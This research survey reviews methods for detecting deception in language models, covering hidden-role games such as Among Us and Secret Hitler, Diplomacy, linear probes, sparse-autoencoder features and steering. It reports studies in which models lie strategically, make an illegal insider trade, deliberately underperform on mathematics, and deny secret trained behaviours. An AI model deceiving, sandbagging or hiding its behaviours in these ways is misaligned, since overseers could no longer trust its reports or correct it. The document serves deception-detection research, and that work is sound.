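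In the studies with people, three experts rated the hypotheses from the summaries as the most helpful, although these did worst in the automated test. Yan and colleagues then asked 32 volunteers to tell early excerpts from late ones, with and without a hint. Some hints improved accuracy and others reduced it. One about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Each hint received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are rough, but the results show that an explanation that sounds plausible to experts may not help people predict anything.

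Yan and colleagues also turned ten of the grouped hypotheses into advice and added it to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. They describe ten games with the advice and ten without, but their reported test statistic (t = 2.91) matches 20 games of each. Ten of each would give about 2.06, which is borderline significant.

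Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the autoencoder found anything special, because other strategic advice also helps. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built the software that Yan and colleagues used. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, they rewrote the prompt to urge more attacks, and a small model that had won three of ten games as France then won nine.

### Probing a Diplomacy player directly

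As of December 2026, no published study seems to have probed a Diplomacy-playing network's activations for what other players intend. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes deception probes trained on a speaker's activations, but in other settings.

CICERO would be a good opponent for such a study because researchers can choose when it lies. Its language model writes messages based on whatever plan it receives. A researcher could give the language model the real plan on a random half of turns and a decoy on the other half, made of moves that CICERO had considered and rejected. CICERO would play the real plan either way. If the researcher also stopped CICERO from revising its plan during the turn, the lies would be deliberate and reliably labeled, with no changes of mind among them.

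An open-weight language model would play against CICERO, and a probe on the model's activations would try to predict whether CICERO's latest promise matched its real plan. CICERO writes both the real and the false promises, so the wording should offer few clues, but a text classifier would have to confirm this. The main evidence would come from the board, because false promises describe moves that serve CICERO less well than its real plan. If the probe did better than the text classifier, the model would probably have combined the promise with CICERO's interests. A prediction from CICERO's own position values would show how well those interests predict false promises.

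Duffy and colleagues' software already prompts each model, after every round of talks, to rate the other powers on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. A similar question about the latest promise would give a stated belief to compare with the probe's output.

Steering could then test whether the belief affects play. Pushing the activations towards "this promise is false" should make the model defend the territory that the betrayal would expose, with much less effect on orders elsewhere. If the model became more defensive everywhere, the direction would more likely represent general caution than a belief about CICERO's plan.

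## Detecting deception from activations in hidden-role games and beyond them

In the proposed Diplomacy experiment, the probe reads the activations of the player who receives a promise. Most research on deception probes instead uses the speaker's activations to detect whether a model is misleading someone. Hidden-role games provide many examples of deception. In Among Us, Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, as in The Chameleon, a program secretly gives a few players a hostile role, and the others try to identify them by talking. The program records each player's role, so researchers can easily label statements by the speaker's side. But these labels don't reliably identify lies, because hostile players often tell the truth and the others sometimes lie.

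### Four labels for the same meeting

In Among Us, most players are Crewmates, who have tasks to finish on a spaceship. The rest are Impostors, who kill Crewmates and pretend to do tasks. When someone reports a body, the survivors hold a meeting and vote on whom to eject.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, quote a turn from one such game between language models. An Impostor, blue, had killed red and then pretended to do a task in another room. At the next meeting, blue suggested discussing which tasks people had finished and where they had been. The suggestion contained nothing false, but blue had just planned "a concise and misleading statement to deflect attention" in its private reasoning.

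The table adds four invented statements that players could have made at the same meeting. Purple is the second Impostor and green is a Crewmate. A knowing falsehood is a statement the speaker believes is false.

| Statement | False? | Knowing falsehood? | Meant to mislead? | From an Impostor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: let's discuss who was where | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blue: I was in Admin the whole time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
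| Blue: red is dead | No | No | No | Yes |
| Green, fooled by purple's pretence: purple was doing a task | Yes | No | No | No |
| Green, inventing a story to test blue: I saw blue use a vent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The four labels agree only on blue's alibi. A knowing falsehood can be true under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition. If green claimed that blue was near the body but believed that blue had been somewhere else, the claim would count as a knowing falsehood even though blue was in fact near the body.

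Published studies use different columns of this table. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a study of Mafia, defines everything a mafia player says as a lie. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) labels individual messages in Avalon, because players on both sides may lie. According to *WOLF* (2025), several earlier benchmarks recorded who won or who was eliminated but not which statements were lies.

Researchers' labels can depart from even a careful definition. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define lying as intentionally saying something incorrect, and deception as any statement or action that aims to mislead for advantage. But they had GPT-4o-mini label the turns and told it to judge lying purely by factual correctness, which would make green's honest mistake about purple a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues label knowing falsehoods and meant to exclude statements that mislead without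 a false claim. Blue's proposal is such a statement, but their dataset includes it as an example of a turn with no falsehood.

Labelling by role also brings in differences unrelated to honesty. In Werewolf, the wolves know who their teammates are, and some villagers have special powers whose results they are expected to report. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by comparing only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, in 150 Chinese-language games among 12 models. The wolves used more emotionally intense language, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), which also appears in unemotional arguments such as "too much of a coincidence". A detector trained on roles could learn to count that word instead of detecting deception.

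### Probes that pick out Impostors

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of Among Us has five Crewmates and two Impostors, all played by language models. The prompts explain the rules and give each player its role, but include no examples of deceptive play. In 2,054 games among 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were much better Impostors than the others but not clearly better at finding Impostors. These comparisons use ratings based on wins, so they also reflect how well a model moves and kills.

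For their probe experiments, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used 400 games played by Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. They trained linear probes on Phi-4's activations using data from outside the game. One training set consisted of factual questions and answers, preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. Another set, from earlier work, similarly contrasted honest and dishonest instructions.

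The probe trained on the second set reached an AUROC of 0.99 for deception in Among Us and 0.94 for lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that probes trained on "pretend" instructions stayed above 0.95 even when they scored only the deceptive statement and not the written reasoning before it.

They also note that the deception label was "very correlated" with the Impostor role. Each player's prompt states their role, and a transformer can carry that information forward to any later token. A probe could therefore score close to 0.99 by detecting that the model had been told it was an Impostor, and a program that searched the prompt for "You are an Impostor" would probably do about as well. That would leave almost none of the headroom that Garg asks for. The lower score for lying fits this explanation, because Impostors lie on only some turns. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that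 the probes might be responding to words associated with the roles, and they saw the probes fire on harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

Comparing true and false statements by Impostors alone would remove the effect of the role. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset allows this, with 1,616 true and 1,616 false statements from each side. Crewmates rarely lie, though, so the researchers had models replay Crewmates' turns with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood, then deleted that instruction from the record. These lies may read differently from lies a model chose to tell.

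Another test by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggests that their probes respond to a dishonest stance more than to falsehood. The probes failed on TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers to factual questions, without a preceding instruction to pretend. The false answers came from the dataset, so Phi-4 had no reason to be dishonest. When the researchers gave it the opening words of some false answers, it often completed them truthfully. For instance, given the start of the claim that crossed eyes get stuck, it wrote that they get tired and sore.

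Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between honest and dishonest answers outside the game. They scored the features on telling Impostors from Crewmates, so the results concern roles rather than lies. Two features did well, one described as "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" (AUROC 0.967) and one for acts of deception (0.851).

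Most of the other features were much less useful. Four scored exactly 0.500, as a feature that never fires would. A feature for contexts involving deception or lying scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for Crewmates. This makes some sense because Crewmates spend their meetings discussing who might be lying.

Steering with the top features did not make Impostors more honest. Weak steering left Llama 3.3 70B playing as before, and strong steering made it ramble about honesty without choosing a valid action. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried these settings by hand and give no success rates.

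### A game in which every model lied

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reduces the hidden-role game Secret Hitler to one decision. The model reads an invented record of the earlier rounds and learns that it is the secret Fascist leader. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. A law forbids lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, but may win if it lies.

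All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, as did all six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs in place of the political parties. But lying at least once is a weak measure, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, but only a 19% chance in 2. The result shows that all these models can lie in this situation, but doesn't measure how often they do.

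DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined sparse-autoencoder features in a Gemma model. Another language model had written a description of each feature based on texts that activate it. Features described as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one feature, for secrecy, activated reliably.

They also tried more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, setting them to their minimum or maximum. None of these changes stopped the lying. The model went on claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it did work for some topics.

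### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The successful probes and the failed features are different kinds of detector. Researchers fit a probe to examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, whereas a feature's description summarises the texts that activate it. A feature for "deception and betrayal" may therefore respond to stories about betrayal but not when the model itself lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso started from features that separated honest from dishonest answers, while DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the descriptions for words about deception. Even with the better selection method, only two of ten features worked well in Among Us, and the best was labelled honesty rather than deception. The two studies therefore largely agree that descriptions are a poor guide to which features detect deception.

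They also made different comparisons. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared Impostors with Crewmates. In Secret Agenda, the model always has the hostile role, so a feature that tracks the role might be active whether the model lies or confesses. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report training a linear probe on this game, so their results provide little evidence about whether one would succeed.

Both studies failed to reduce lying by steering. This is weaker evidence than two independent failures would be, because both used Llama 3.3 70B and features from the company Goodfire. Steering a single feature may fail because the decision to lie depends on many features together, or because the feature only reflects a role that the prompt also gives the model.

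DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a different task, where a simulated trader receives an illegal tip. Over 149 prompts, activity across many features separated responses that made the trade from refusals. The features that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. I would expect these to differ between trading and refusing even without deception, so I don't think this is evidence of a deception detector.

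### Most of the deception is vague

Outright lies may be uncommon even among players whose job is to deceive. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every role. They used Gemini to sort deceptive statements into three kinds:

- Falsification: a player who has just killed someone in Electrical claims to have been in Medbay.
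- Concealment: a player says that it finished its tasks quickly and leaves out a killing nearby.
- Equivocation: a player says that it was near Storage earlier but didn't really see what happened.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were incomplete or impossible to classify. If the same proportions held elsewhere, a perfect detector of false statements would catch only about one in 45 deceptive statements.

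Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, which leaves a lot of room for error in the figures for categories as small as 2.2%. Equivocation was also the most common category for Crewmates, so the label may often reflect vagueness rather than an intent to mislead. Stronger models might lie more boldly than Llama 3.2.

Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections, and they interpret it as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections tend to have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind. None of the three kinds of deception predicted whether the Impostors would win.

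A vague answer is much harder to label than a false one. We can check in the game log whether blue was in Medbay, but not whether a player who says "I didn't really see what happened" is being evasive or honest. Datasets of knowing falsehoods avoid this problem by leaving such answers out, while datasets labelled by role include all of them, honest or not.

### How far types of deception share a direction

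Whether a probe trained in one setting works in another depends partly on whether the model represents different kinds of deception in similar ways. The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers give the model simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It skips the statement's last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

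Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%. The probe's AUROC, which was above 0.96 in tests on insider trading and deliberate underperformance, doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe may therefore rank answers well even though it misses about a quarter of the deceptive ones at a strict threshold. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it also tends to flag innocent fiction and role-play.

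Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B to see which choices affected performance. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, evasions, white lies and partial truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

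| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The default "pretend" instructions | 0.689 |
| The best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is slightly inflated, because picking the best of 16 probes on the test data partly selects for luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on half of a dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so a large part of the advantage is real.

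Probes trained directly on each dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within each dataset. Some of that information may be specific to the dataset, as the word "Impostor" is to Among Us.

Scores from the 16 probes were correlated, so the probes were not independent detectors. Those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 within their group, and those for bluffs, concealment and overt lies formed a looser group, with an average of 0.53. If Among Us players mostly equivocate, a probe trained on overt lies may be the wrong one to use, although nobody has tested this on Milkowski and Weninger's games.

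Natarajan and colleagues told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who protects the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about faults in its software. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond when a role calls for a lie, even if the model doesn't tell one. An Impostor who says something true is in a similar position, because that role also calls for lies.

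#### Lies that nobody asked for

All these probes were trained on models instructed to be dishonest. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told because the situation gave it a reason to. Each prompt contained a true fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. The spontaneous version replaced this instruction with an incentive, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model had deceived.

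For each setting, Luikham took the difference between average activations in deceptive and honest answers as a direction. Luikham then compared the two settings' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. The two directions therefore share a substantial component, but most of each is different.

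The table shows how well probes carried over, using the best results that Luikham reports for each combination. Balanced accuracy is 50% for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

The transfer that matters in practice is from instructed to spontaneous deception, and the loss there looks small. It was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed answers recognised 99.5% of honest spontaneous answers, but only 39.3% of omissions and 16.4% of fabrications. Omission is closer than fabrication to what Among Us players usually do.

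Luikham's steering worked, unlike the attempts with labelled features. On spontaneous prompts, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the average omission score from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, and subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it to 14.0. In a small number of cases where the model had made something up, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

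Luikham steered along an average difference over 14 layers, which probably affects many features at once. This may explain why the method succeeded where single features had failed, though the model and task also differed. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. Probes for spontaneous deception were right only 53% of the time at that token, so deception was best detected elsewhere.

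*Rift* (2026) found more in common between types of deception. It trained probes on role-played lies and tested them on a bluffing game, in which the model had to make a user believe something false. It also trained probes on the game and tested them on the role-played lies. The probes transferred in both directions and across several model families, and a probe trained on English lies worked almost perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the model was instructed to deceive in both the role-play and the game, so a probe that detected the instruction rather than the deception could also transfer.

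Cooney and colleagues tested a bigger change by training models to have a secret behaviour, such as underperforming on mathematics questions in English, and to deny it when asked. When the original models lied on instruction, two linear probes and a classifier based on the model's word probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm that the models knew they were lying.

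More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 kinds of conversation and game, and the probes detected several unfamiliar kinds of falsehood well. Among Us and Werewolf supplied only about 8% of the examples, so it is unclear how much these games contributed.

### Can games provide reliable labels?

Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Games solve some of the problems they describe better than others.

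One problem is telling a strategy from a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, a reflex is more likely.

Games are well suited to this kind of test because a researcher can replay a turn and change one fact. Suppose blue claims to have been in Admin the whole time. In the replay, the researcher would add to blue's prompt that orange saw blue near the body and is about to speak. If blue chooses lies for their effect on listeners, it should drop the alibi or try to discredit orange, but if it has only learned to deny everything, it would repeat the alibi. Repeating this over many turns would let the researcher label strategic lying without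 relying on the player's own account of its motives.

Another problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had accepted what the prompt said, its answers were not lies. This is less of a problem in games, because the relevant facts are in the player's own record, as when Blue's prompt lists the killing and its time.

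A player can still lose track of what has happened in the game. In a sample turn that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso print, an Impostor's memory note lists its location as Medbay, but the game information lists it as Electrical, because the Impostor had moved since writing the note. If that player later said it had been in Medbay on that turn, the log would show the statement was false, but the player could have been relying on the outdated note. After the game, when the player no longer had a reason to lie, researchers could ask it where it had been. A correct answer would be decent evidence that it had known the truth.

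Games help much less with role-play. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model plays a secret agent being questioned by the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. An author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to fool the reader, so a detector of deceptive intent arguably shouldn't fire here.

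Unlike the secret-agent story, Among Us has listeners who can be misled. If the Crewmates believe blue's alibi, they may eject an innocent player. But blue's prompt assigns it the role of Impostor, every player knows that some of the others will lie, and nobody outside the game is deceived. People who want deception detectors mostly worry about models that mislead their users or developers, which an Impostor doesn't need to do.

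The AUROC of 0.99 doesn't show whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or only that the model is playing a dishonest character. In the training data the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, and in the game it was told to be an Impostor, so a probe that detects only role-play should also transfer almost perfectly from one to the other.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest using games that don't tie deception to a fixed role. Diplomacy is one, since players choose whom to betray. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset includes another, in which a buyer and a seller bargain over an item whose condition only the seller knows. In one game, the seller knew a laptop had often run hot for whole days but told the buyer it had no overheating issues. The role of seller doesn't require a lie, so the falsehood is more clearly the model's own choice.

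Even in these games, a player's role partly predicts whether a message is false. Sellers sent 77% of the false messages and 43% of the true ones, so a detector that labeled every seller's message false and every buyer's message true would be right about two times in three. Researchers should therefore test a probe on sellers and buyers separately.

A stricter transfer test could combine the two kinds of game. A researcher would train a probe to separate true from false statements by Impostors, leaving out Crewmates, and then apply it to true and false statements by sellers. The probe could not rely on the word "Impostor" or the villain role, because both are present in every training example and absent from every test example. Training a text classifier on the same statements would show whether the wording alone was enough. The labels would still cover only knowing falsehoods, so the test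 would miss vague answers like blue's. Since the model playing a seller may represent the whole negotiation as a game, a probe that passed might still fail on a model that was deceiving its developers.
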